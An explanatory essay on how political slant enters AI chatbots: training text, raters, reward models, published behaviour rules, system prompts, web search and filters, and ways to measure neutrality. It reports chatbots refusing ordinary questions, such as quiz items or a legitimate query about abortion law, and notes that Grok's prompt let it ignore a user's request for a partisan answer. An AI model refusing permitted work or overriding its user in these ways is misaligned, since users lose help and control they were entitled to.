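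This effect doesn't inherently favour the left or the right. If 60 percent of raters preferred an answer that set out both sides of the wage debate, nearly every answer would set out both sides, by the same arithmetic. But a modest imbalance among the raters can matter a great deal, so a developer can't defend a one-sided chatbot by pointing out that its raters were fairly evenly split.

### Where a slant enters

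In practice, raters may seldom see answers with opposing political content, although the worked example assumes they do. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed several small Llama and Qwen models through fine-tuning, repeatedly asking them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Most of the change came early, when the models learned from example answers. Training one Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, hardly made it more neutral but raised its probability of giving a supportive answer by 15 points. About 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67 percent of those in Alpaca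 were supportive. Developers mostly use both sets to teach models to follow instructions, so they could give a chatbot a view on immigration without meaning to.

Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the paired responses in the datasets, which differed mainly in length, tone and style. They call the changes minimal, which seems to understate them, because on climate change two of the three training methods raised the probability of a supportive answer by 20 and 27 percentage points.

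They also built 9,453 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair supporting a position and the other opposing it. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, strongly amplified a stance the model already held and moved the model partway towards one it didn't. The classic method, with a reward model and the penalty described above, changed support for immigration by two points at most, though lowering the penalty weight allowed larger changes. The 98-to-2 result is therefore a theoretical end point, and actual training can stop well short of it.

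Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and it can inherit that model's values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the models on the same ratings, yet the one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the one based on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

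To check the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models with identical ratings and settings. The gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed during training, but closing it took roughly 100,000 or more rated pairs. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. The models differed in how they scored words about relationships and words about individual achievement, not in whether they leaned left or right, but the results still show that a reward model's scores do not simply reflect what raters want. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) used survey questions and reached a compatible result. Reward models consistently favoured some social groups' opinions over others', but how closely they matched any group depended mostly on which reward model the researchers used.

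Reward models can also have a political slant. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested them on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic. Three open reward models trained on human preferences all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The researchers then trained new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, using three sizes of base model and four sets of facts, such as school science and simple claims about the world. They first removed the few political items from these sets. Left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap usually grew with model size.

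One possible explanation for the slant was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used more negatives, for instance, the reward model might score them similarly. A simple program using only short runs of words reproduced the slant for only one of the four fact sets. Fulay and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

Studies also disagree about which stage produces the slant. As Fulay and colleagues report, Santurkar's team found that base models started out further to the right and moved left after fine-tuning. Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3, a recent open model, already leaned in the same direction as its fine-tuned versions. The two studies used different models and different questions (opinion polls in the first, statements from European voting guides in the second). Base models also answer questions erratically, which makes their views hard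 to measure. Neither study is enough to conclude that fine-tuning always or never moves models left.

### Political figures in six languages

If developers' choices matter, models from different companies and countries should describe the same people differently. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, using 19 models and 3,991 political figures. They asked each model who each person was, without asking for its opinion, in whichever of the six official United Nations languages it supported. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked how the writer probably felt about the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive".

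Chatbots' views of public figures varied with both the language of the question and the developer's home country. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were more favourable to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Among American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with equality and sustainability, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

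When one model's answers change with the language, the text available in that language is an obvious possible cause, and Waight's experiment makes it more plausible. It can't fully explain the gap between Gemini and Grok, because both were answering in English. Their developers may have chosen different text, examples or raters. Some of the gap might also come from the grading, since each model graded its own descriptions.

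The study's evidence does not fully support its title. Buyl and colleagues did not measure the views of anyone at these companies, and say they did not aim to identify causes. A company whose staff all opposed a higher minimum wage could still release a model whose answers favoured one, if the company used someone else's base model or a convenient set of training examples.

### Telling the explanations apart

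A model might favour a higher minimum wage because of its training text, its raters, or the instructions those raters received, or because the facts support that view. More than one of these could contribute, and each requires a different test.

To test the text's influence, a developer would pretrain two models on different mixes of left-leaning and right-leaning writing and treat them identically afterwards. If the text shapes their views, the models should differ on wages. This would apply Waight's experiment to party politics and show whether the text causes the difference, which Ceron's correlations cannot. To test the raters' influence, the developer would keep the base model fixed and have supporters and opponents of the wage increase rate the same pairs of answers under the same instructions. The developer would need many ratings, because Christian's results suggest that with too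 few, the base model's influence could hide a real difference between the groups.

The effect of rating instructions needs a separate test, because raters can produce a slant they don't share. If the instructions tell them to reward compassion, a rater who opposes the increase may still rate a warm answer about low-paid workers highly. The developer could randomly assign raters different instructions and compare the resulting reward models. None of the studies described here did this, so they can't separate the effect of raters' beliefs from that of their instructions.

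The factual explanation is the hardest to judge, because an accurate chatbot will sometimes agree with one side more than the other. This may explain part of what Fulay and colleagues found on climate change, where some political statements conflict with well-established science. But accuracy should produce a slant only where the facts favour one side. Training on true statements shouldn't produce a preference about whether workers ought to have more bargaining power, or how to weigh higher pay against lost jobs.

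Fulay's results fit this prediction for the minimum wage but not for labour unions. Summing the coefficients in their analysis shows that the reward models trained on facts scored left-leaning statements about the minimum wage only about 0.01 higher than right-leaning ones, which is probably indistinguishable from zero. The gap for labour unions was about 0.23, which school science lessons are unlikely to explain. The reward models trained on human preferences did favour left-leaning statements about the minimum wage, by about 0.6 on their own scoring scale. This is only weak evidence that the ratings were the source, because those reward models also had different base models. A better test would sort the statements into checkable claims and value judgements, then train reward models on the same facts, starting from base models with different pretraining text. If the preference for unions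 changed with the base model, the pretraining text would be the likelier source; otherwise, the researchers would have to re-examine the supposedly neutral facts.

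## Written rules, system prompts, web search and filters

A model can pick up habits in training that its developer never chose. One small Llama model, for example, picked up a stance on immigration from a set of machine-written examples. Developers write behaviour rules partly to correct such habits, and use them to guide later training. They also add a system prompt, web search and an output filter. These run only when somebody asks a question, so a company can change them without retraining the model.

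### Turning a document into behaviour

The rules for Claude are in Anthropic's *Claude’s constitution*, which the company treats as the final authority on how the model should behave. Publishing rules doesn't change a model's answers by itself, but Anthropic also uses the text at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce synthetic training data. For example, Claude might draft several answers to the minimum-wage question and rank them by how well they fit the constitution, and further training would reward the highest-ranked answers. This replaces part of the raters' work, but a model still has to interpret the document. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

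OpenAI's models also do not yet fully follow the latest version of the company's written rules, according to 林 (2026) in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, a Taiwanese news report. OpenAI introduced this version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and organised it around five values that include harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent.

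### What the rules ask for when people disagree

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the rules, sorts questions by type in a chapter called "Seek the truth together". On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But if the question is about a fundamental human rights violation, such as whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should clearly answer that the violation is wrong.

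Few people will object to those two examples, but the category is harder to apply elsewhere. Many opponents of abortion believe that it violates a right to life, and many supporters believe that banning it violates a woman's right over her own body. Both sides can appeal to a fundamental right, so somebody at OpenAI has to decide whether the question is open or closed. The Spec's warning against "false neutrality" where there is no "valid opposing perspective" is also hard to apply. Its examples are whether tall people should be allowed to play sports and whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war. Both are easy, so they give little help with the cases that people fight about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, similarly complains that many of the examples added in October 2026 have "overdetermined" answers.

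For topics with several perspectives, OpenAI wants the model to describe "significant views" and give them attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict. In the YouGov poll mentioned earlier, 68 percent of Americans supported a $15 minimum wage. A 500-word answer divided according to public opinion would give 340 words to the case for the increase and 160 to the case against, if everyone else counted as an opponent. An answer based on the economic evidence, or on opinion among economists, might divide the space quite differently. Someone also has to choose whose acceptance counts, since a view can be marginal in one country and dominant in another.

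Even OpenAI's model answers contain choices of this kind. The recommended reply to a question about whether taxes on the wealthy should rise gives 54 words to the case for and 64 to the case against. But it mostly states the benefits directly (higher taxes "can generate significant revenue"), while it attributes the main costs to opponents, who "suggest" that growth could suffer. The difference is small enough that a reader might not notice it, and counting words wouldn't reveal it.

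Because objectivity is only a default, the model may take a side on request. If a user asks for an argument for a three-storey limit on city buildings, the model should provide one without lecturing them on housing supply. If a user insists that the model pick a side in an unspecified debate, OpenAI suggests that it flip an imaginary coin. 林 reports that the October 2026 version keeps objectivity as a default and adds that the model should not guess which viewpoint a user would like. Mowshowitz judged the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

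OpenAI leaves so much to the user because training models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a fair argument for restraint, but the company still makes some moral judgments. It decided that slavery is a closed question and euthanasia an open one, and that no user can switch off the ban on praising violent extremism. When OpenAI compared its rules with the preferences of members of the public, agreement was high on objectivity as a principle. The disagreements were mostly about limits on speech, including political content, which suggests that people like the principle more than some of its applications.

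In its post on political even-handedness, Anthropic says it wants Claude to "be seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". Under the post's guidelines, Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should stay factually accurate, and should give the best case for most viewpoints when asked. It should also present more than one perspective where empirical or moral consensus is lacking.

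The word "most" leaves Anthropic to decide which viewpoints don't qualify. "Consensus" raises the same problem as OpenAI's "acceptance", and it also makes the chatbot's answer depend on when the question is asked. Americans had no moral consensus against slavery in 1850, so a chatbot following this guideline then would have set out both sides. OpenAI's exception for human rights avoids that result, but only because OpenAI decides the answer itself.

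xAI put its rules for Grok in the system prompt. *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), a copy posted by a third party, includes an instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that have good empirical support. Evidence is a sensible requirement, but it applies to every claim, so naming one kind mainly encourages the model to make more of that kind. Another line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media and from users of X, Musk's social network, are biased. xAI also differed from OpenAI on requests for a partisan answer. If a user tried to force one on a subjective political question, Grok could ignore the restriction and look for a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". That gives Grok more room to resist a loaded question and its user less control.

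Google and Meta have published less detail on contested questions. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app mostly list harms to avoid. Meta wanted its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, to be able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. The phrase implies that there are two sides, but in the minimum wage debate, some people would abolish it, some would tie it to prices, and some would leave it to the states.

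### The system prompt

A system prompt changes the text from which the model calculates each next word. If it contains the line "Present the main arguments on each side of policy questions", words that begin a balanced answer become more probable, although the numbers stored in the model do not change. The company can therefore alter the chatbot's answers within hours by editing the line, or remove its effect as quickly by deleting it. Fine-tuning for the same purpose would require new examples, computing time and another round of tests.

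A system prompt can supply a fact, such as the federal minimum wage, but not a thorough knowledge of labour economics. A single sentence in the prompt may also fail to override a habit the model learned in training, and a general instruction can affect topics its author never considered. For example, an instruction to be "sceptical of official sources" might make answers about a government's job figures more careful and answers about vaccines worse.

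Companies can change system prompts quickly, which also makes mistakes easier. Neowin reported that xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after someone bypassed its review process in May 2025 and made an unauthorised change. Publishing them lets outsiders read the instructions, but only if the published text is complete. The programmer Simon Willison found that the published history was missing a line that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts that July.

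A business that builds on another company's model can instruct the chatbot to be partisan, even if the model is neutral by default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved reply begins with "No". OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. An employers' association could build a wage adviser that always argues against an increase, and a union could build one that always argues for it. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where other companies' customisations must not introduce biases or omissions that could undermine people's ability to form informed opinions.

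### Web search

The web pages a chatbot finds can change its answer even if the model and system prompt stay the same. The model can summarise a page fairly and still pass on its slant, because it may have no information about who paid for the page or what the publisher left out.

Before the 2026 US midterm elections, NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, tested whether chatbots cite partisan sites that look like local newspapers. Its analysts gave seven chatbots prompts involving twelve such sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, and published the results in Politico on 25 September. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2 percent of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 13 answers (7.7 percent), a partisan site was the only source the chatbot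 named in the answer itself.

The rates ranged from 70.8 percent for ChatGPT to 29.2 percent for Grok. If each chatbot answered the same number of prompts, that is 17 answers out of 24 against 7, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in the middle mean little, with 13 such answers each for Copilot and Perplexity and 12 for Claude. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the finding because it charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Because the prompts involved these particular sites, the overall rate probably overstates how often ordinary voters would see such an answer.

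Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of the answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9 percent. This gap may reflect how much each side published rather than a left-leaning bias in the models. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks published much more often during the period. If they had produced three times as many relevant articles, a chatbot that picked relevant articles at random would have cited them three times as often, almost exactly the ratio NewsGuard found. That procedure would be neutral, but it would give more space to whichever side published more. A developer could limit how often its chatbot cites any one network, but the developer would then be choosing sources by their politics.

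For example, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District care about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat, Sean McCann, first and credited him with the most detailed published plan, linking to the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 stories on that site were about McCann, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). The site belongs to a network whose operators NPR couldn't identify, and ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of NPR's test responses, about half of them. Huo (2026) found in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that Google's products avoided promoting these sites, so a developer can evidently do something about them.

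The technique works for either party. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, describes a Washington Post test of the Ballot Brief, a site that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' election answers. ChatGPT cited it in 22 percent of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75 percent. Claude at first relied on established nonprofit voter guides, but in the Post's second round of tests it also frequently linked to the Ballot Brief. A developer can't assume that a test result still holds months later, even if it hasn't changed the chatbot.

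Better sources often exist. States United, an American pro-democracy organisation, examined nearly 1,000 AI-generated answers about elections in six states. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in 39.4 percent of its responses, and Google's AI did so in 55.6 percent. Preferring the official site is hardly a political choice when the question is about an election date or postal voting rules, but official sites are less help in judging which candidate has the better wage policy.

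Foreign state media enter chatbots' answers by the same route. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that researchers put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and found that 35 percent of the answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled outlets such as China's Global Times or Russia's RT. Such a citation can be appropriate, since an answer about Russia's position may need a Russian source. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely the same rates as search engines linked to them. The chatbots also failed the test less often than the search engines. A chatbot failed if it repeated a false narrative, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page showed only false information. Chatbots therefore seem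 to share a problem that search engines already had, and in some ways to have reduced it. But search results leave readers to compare publishers themselves, while a chatbot has usually merged its sources into one account before readers see a link.

### Refusals and output filters

A chatbot may decline to answer because training has made words like "I can't help with that" probable, or because an output filter has replaced what the model wrote. The two can look the same to the user, but a company can switch off a filter at once, while removing a learned refusal usually takes more training.

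OpenAI tells its models not to avoid a topic only because it is controversial, arguing that refusing "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Its example is a question about Tiananmen Square, where the Chinese army killed pro-democracy protesters in 1989. OpenAI rules out both a stock reply ("Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else.") and a pleasant paragraph about the square's monuments and celebrations that leaves out the massacre. The stock reply could come from a model or a filter, but the paragraph almost certainly comes from a model, since filters normally delete text or replace it with a fixed message.

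Chinese chatbots, whose makers are subject to political censorship law, have shown control both by filters and within the model itself. When DeepSeek's app became popular in early 2025, users saw it begin answers on sensitive subjects and then replace them with a stock refusal. This suggests a filter, because a system prompt or training would have changed the answer from its first words. DeepSeek also let people download R1, the model behind the app. When people ran it on their own computers, the deletions did not occur, but R1 still often refused such questions or repeated the government's position.

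Downloadable models let researchers measure how much each kind of control contributes. Suppose a researcher asks a company's app 100 questions about Chinese politics and gets no real answer to 60. She then asks the downloaded model the same questions, without a system prompt or web search, and it refuses 25. If those 25 are among the 60, something the company added probably accounts for the other 35. That might be a filter, a system prompt or a restriction on search, though the app might also be running a different version of the model. To identify the filter's share, she would need to look for answers that disappear partway through, or get the company to run the app with the filter off.

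Counting refusals would still miss influence on the content of answers, which is harder to see. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues described earlier, a Llama model trained on articles scripted by the Chinese government called China a democratic country, with no filter involved. A model like that could answer all 100 questions and score zero for refusals. Researchers therefore need to compare the content of the answers as well as the number of refusals.

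A filter can't repair a one-sided answer, because it can remove text but can't supply the missing side. Blocking both sides equally doesn't guarantee a neutral effect either. If a filter deletes both praise and criticism of a national leader in a country where the official media publish only praise, critics lose one of their few outlets, while supporters lose almost nothing.

American companies have mostly moved towards answering more. Google restricted Gemini's answers about elections in 2024, but Gemini was among the chatbots that answered NewsGuard's election prompts in September 2026. Answering more can also lead to more errors. NewsGuard's 2025 audit tested leading chatbots with false claims from the news. The chatbots had sometimes refused to answer a year earlier, but this time they refused none of the prompts, and 35 percent of their answers were wrong. A refusal that links to the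 official site is better than a confident mistake for a voter who wants a polling-station address, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to understand the arguments about the minimum wage.

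## What a neutral answer to a contested question looks like

Most of the behaviour rules that AI companies publish call for balanced answers to contested questions but give no way to recognise one. Fisher and colleagues hold that complete neutrality is impossible, but describe eight techniques for getting closer to it. Four apply to a single answer, three to a chatbot's behaviour across all its users, and one to all the chatbots on the market. If a user types "Should abortion be legal?", each technique leads to a different reply and has a different drawback.

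### Declining to answer

The chatbot could refuse to answer, which favours neither side on its face and which nobody can misread, but the user learns nothing. When Brookings gave chatbots two political quizzes, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. Models also refuse by mistake. A model trained to avoid the abortion debate might refuse a woman who only asks how late in pregnancy her state allows the procedure. And a chatbot that will write the case for legal abortion but not the case against it is slanted, even if each refusal looks neutral.

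Avoidance means giving related information without answering the question. In Fisher and colleagues' example, a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the model replies that "K-12 education serves students between the ages of 5 and 18". On abortion, the chatbot might say only that the law differs from state to state. Formally, the reply must differ in meaning from a direct answer by more than some threshold *k*, which Fisher and colleagues would let the user set. A higher *k* is safer but makes the reply less useful.

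*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) instructed models to answer yes or no, and the models nearly always did. The clearest exceptions were on abortion and LGBT rights, where some models sometimes gave a balanced response instead, though the rate of such responses did not exceed 11 percent in any setting.

### Presenting all reasonable views

A fuller reply would present every reasonable view, an approach that Fisher and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism". On abortion, it might include the view that a fetus has a right to life from conception, the view that a woman's right over her own body is decisive, and positions in between that allow early abortions or make exceptions for rape. Such replies can become long and tiring to read. Someone must also decide which views are reasonable, and Rawls, the source of the idea, deliberately left that word vague.

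In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans to write down their opinions and vote on one another's statements. They treated each group of people who voted alike as one viewpoint, and scored an answer by the share of viewpoints it covers. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 for how well the answer represents them. They found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered only the case for stricter laws (held by 61 percent) and one mixed position (5 percent) would score 2/6, or 0.33, although it would represent about two-thirds of the participants.

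Across 60 questions, eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average. The score was still only 0.687 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it. A chatbot that gives "both sides" may therefore leave out several groups of people.

Including views that nobody holds doesn't lower an answer's coverage, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs coverage with "validity", the share of an answer's views that people actually hold. Suppose people hold four distinct views on abortion, and an answer gives five views, three of which are among those four. Its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. Both figures depend on who supplied the list of four views.

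The list can also be too generous. Poole-Dayan and colleagues adopt a definition on which an answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Because either condition is enough, a popular falsehood qualifies. This can lead to false balance, where a chatbot presents a weakly supported claim as equal to a well-supported one. For example, some opponents of abortion say that it causes breast cancer, but large studies have not found a link. A chatbot that gave this claim and its denial a paragraph each would mislead readers, however many people believed the claim. It should report what the studies found and give balanced treatment only to the moral question.

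Broadcasters faced the same difficulty from 1949, when the US Fairness Doctrine required them to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture* recounts that many people believe stations responded by avoiding controversy, and that critics of neutrality objected to equal airtime for fringe views. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, thinks that neutral writing should present the best arguments for each main view, but that giving them equal space is not always fair.

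*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that none of three models shifted to false balance when users expressed doubt about established science. Llama instead asserted the scientific consensus almost three times as often.

An answer can include both sides and still lean towards one. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* reanalysed GPT-5.5's political answers and found some leftward preference in 72.6 percent of them, though only 21.1 percent failed to present right-leaning arguments in substance.

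### Labelling the bias

A developer can disclose a slant instead of removing it. Under what Fisher and colleagues call "output transparency", a chatbot could argue that abortion should be legal if it added that the answer reflects a liberal view. But a model may label its own bias incorrectly, and disclosing a bias doesn't cancel its effect. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias.

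"System transparency" means disclosing the slant of the whole chatbot. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label", modelled on food labels, which would show separate scores for economic and social questions and describe the training data and the people who built and tested the model. Before asking about abortion, a user could see that the chatbot leans left on social issues.

But whoever designs the label has to decide where the centre lies. Governments could make labels compulsory, but a ruling party might demand a score for how far the model supports the current leader. Civil society groups would be more independent, but they have little money and usually rely on companies to comply voluntarily.

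### One answer for everyone, or one for each user

"Uniform neutrality" means the reply doesn't depend on who is asking. A Catholic in Texas and an atheist in Maine would get essentially the same answer to the abortion question. This standard is easy to understand and check, but it rules out useful tailoring, and a chatbot could satisfy it by giving everyone the same one-sided essay.

Under "reflective neutrality", a chatbot matches each user's outlook. Fisher and colleagues took the name from therapists who repeat a patient's thought back to stay neutral. A Catholic might read that abortion is wrong, and an atheist that it is a right. The developer favours neither user, but they don't learn why anyone disagrees with them. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief, so a chatbot may move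 towards reflective neutrality without anyone choosing it.

ChatGPT's answers to election questions shift slightly towards the user's own party when it can draw on earlier conversations, according to preliminary results in CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Princeton researchers sent election questions through the accounts of 160 users just before the November midterms, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which didn't know the setting, rated each answer's slant on a seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point. The shift came from what the answers emphasised, which a user would struggle to notice. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended outright how to vote.

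### Many chatbots with different views

The last technique relies on a range of chatbots, rather than any single one, for neutrality. If some chatbots argued for legal abortion and others against, people could compare them, as they can compare newspapers. That takes time, and it works only if people know which way each chatbot leans and the rivals are of similar quality. Brookings found that chatbots on conservative social media sites performed unevenly. There may also be too little variety so far. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, reports that Grok was the only exception.

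### Matching the technique to the question

Developers can use different techniques for different questions, and Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree for choosing between them. "Should abortion be legal?" asks for an opinion, doesn't force a viewpoint, and has a manageable number of commonly debated answers, so the chatbot should present all reasonable views. "Who is the best president?" has too many possible answers, so the chatbot should give partial information or avoid the question. "Should we have slavery?" isn't seriously debated, so the chatbot should answer it directly.

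The tree's last branch is less simple than it looks. Fisher and colleagues wanted direct answers to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6 percent of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8.3 percent of the time and usually set out several views. The Declaration includes a right to paid holidays, about which people reasonably disagree, so Claude's answers were not necessarily too balanced.

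*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) also sets a different standard for each type of request, using rules written by senior experts. It agrees that "should" questions need a balanced answer that doesn't steer the user. But if a user asks for the case against legal abortion, it counts writing that case as neutral and refusing as a failure of neutrality. Under Fisher and colleagues' tree, the chatbot would label the result as partial. For a loaded question, the rules require the model to correct the false premise without overcorrecting.

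### Maximum equal approval

Both schemes recommend a balanced answer to the abortion question, but a chatbot could write thousands of balanced answers, with different arguments and wording. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposed choosing between them by a standard he calls "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. He rejected the idea that a neutral chatbot should leave people's opinions unchanged, because a model trained to do that would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, to stop people from changing their minds. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a chatbot can deceive people using only true facts.

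Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, state it formally. Let *x* be the user's question, *y* a possible answer, and *s*1(*x*, *y*) and *s*2(*x*, *y*) the approval scores that two opposed groups give that answer. An answer lies on the "Pareto frontier" if no other answer would raise one group's score without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is then

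the *y* on the frontier with the smallest |*s*1(*x*, *y*) − *s*2(*x*, *y*)|.

Both parts are necessary. Without the frontier requirement, an answer that insulted everyone and scored 0.1 with each group would count as perfectly neutral. A partisan essay could qualify without the comparison of scores, because any change that pleased its opponents might displease some of its supporters.

In theory, only one pair of scores can win. Along the frontier, one group's score can rise only if the other's falls. If the frontier is continuous and runs from answers that the first group prefers to answers that the second prefers, it crosses the line *s*1 = *s*2 exactly once. Measuring imbalance by the ratio of the scores, or maximising the lower score, leads to the same point. In practice, researchers can test only a few answers and pick the best of those.

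### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues tested the standard on 20 American political issues and released the data as PARETO. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit, ranging from strongly for to strongly against, and collected eight answers to each, 1,600 in all. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, one for each side and one balanced. The balanced answer condensed the two one-sided answers into paragraphs of equal length, between a short opening and a closing that took no side. The limit was 150 words, and the order of the sides varied.

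The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it. The scores below show their average agreement with "I approve of this AI response" over all 20 issues, on a scale where 0 is strong disagreement, 0.5 is neutral, 0.75 is agreement and 1 is strong agreement.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
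|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Liberals scored GPT's default answers 0.12 higher than conservatives did. The gap for Grok's default answers was only 0.01, as small as the gap for the balanced answer. But both sides scored the balanced answer 0.08 higher than Grok's default, so switching Grok to the balanced answer would raise approval on both sides.

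Applying the whole rule to these averages eliminates Grok, Gemini and Llama, because Claude's default scored higher than each of them with conservatives and at least as high with liberals. The other five answers are on the frontier, and the balanced one has the smallest gap. When Stray and colleagues compared the answers issue by issue, the balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and won on 12, while no other type of answer won on more than three. Grok's default was on the frontier for only one issue. Its average was even, but liberals preferred its answers on abortion and conservatives preferred them on deportation.

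The balanced answers came from detailed instructions, while the defaults came from little more than the question and a word limit. Grok might have done as well with the same instructions, so the result doesn't show that GPT is a more neutral model. It does show that a developer can win approval from both sides with a fairly simple method, although 0.68 is still a little short of "agree". Each side rated the balanced answer only 0.06 lower on average, or about 8 percent, than an answer that argued its own side.

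### Is approval the right test?

On abortion, the same move reduced conservative approval by 26 percent. Stray and colleagues reply that the balanced answers were not biased, since each side got a paragraph, and that these participants objected to including the other side at all. That is plausible, because someone who believes that abortion is killing may find even a polite paragraph in its favour offensive. Liberals could react similarly to other issues, and one participant answered a balanced reply with "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

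Such reactions reveal a weakness in the standard. Suppose an answer that gives each side equal space scores 0.70 with supporters of legal abortion but only 0.50 with opponents. A second answer gives opponents two-thirds of the space and scores 0.60 with both. If both answers are on the frontier, the rule favors the second, so the side less willing to hear its rivals gets more space. On average, the study found little sign of this problem, because equal paragraphs won nearly equal approval. Stray and colleagues defend equality as a starting point but accept that one side's approval should sometimes count for more.

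Another objection is that treating two groups equally preserves the advantage of the more powerful one. Defenders of equal treatment reply that it already gives a minority as much weight as a majority, that favouring either side would drive the other away, and that people often disagree about who has the power. In the abortion debate, for example, one side sees women as the vulnerable party and the other sees the unborn that way, so a developer who tried to correct for power would first have to take a side.

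People may also approve of an answer that is false. Andrew Hall, a political economist who has studied how slanted people find chatbots' answers, acknowledges in an article by Stanford GSB that what users see as neutral may be factually wrong. Stray and colleagues left purely factual questions out of their study, arguing that most real controversies involve values as well as facts. They expect people to mark down misleading arguments from the other side, which would push chatbots towards accuracy, but they leave this for future work to test. Such marking down could discourage falsehoods that the other side recognises, but not those that it misses or that both sides believe.

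They also expect critics to say that repeating terrible ideas will spread them. They answer that an idea with enough believers to cause a controversy is no longer fringe, and that people excluded from democratic debate are likely to attack democracy. They would still exclude some content, such as incitement to imminent violence.

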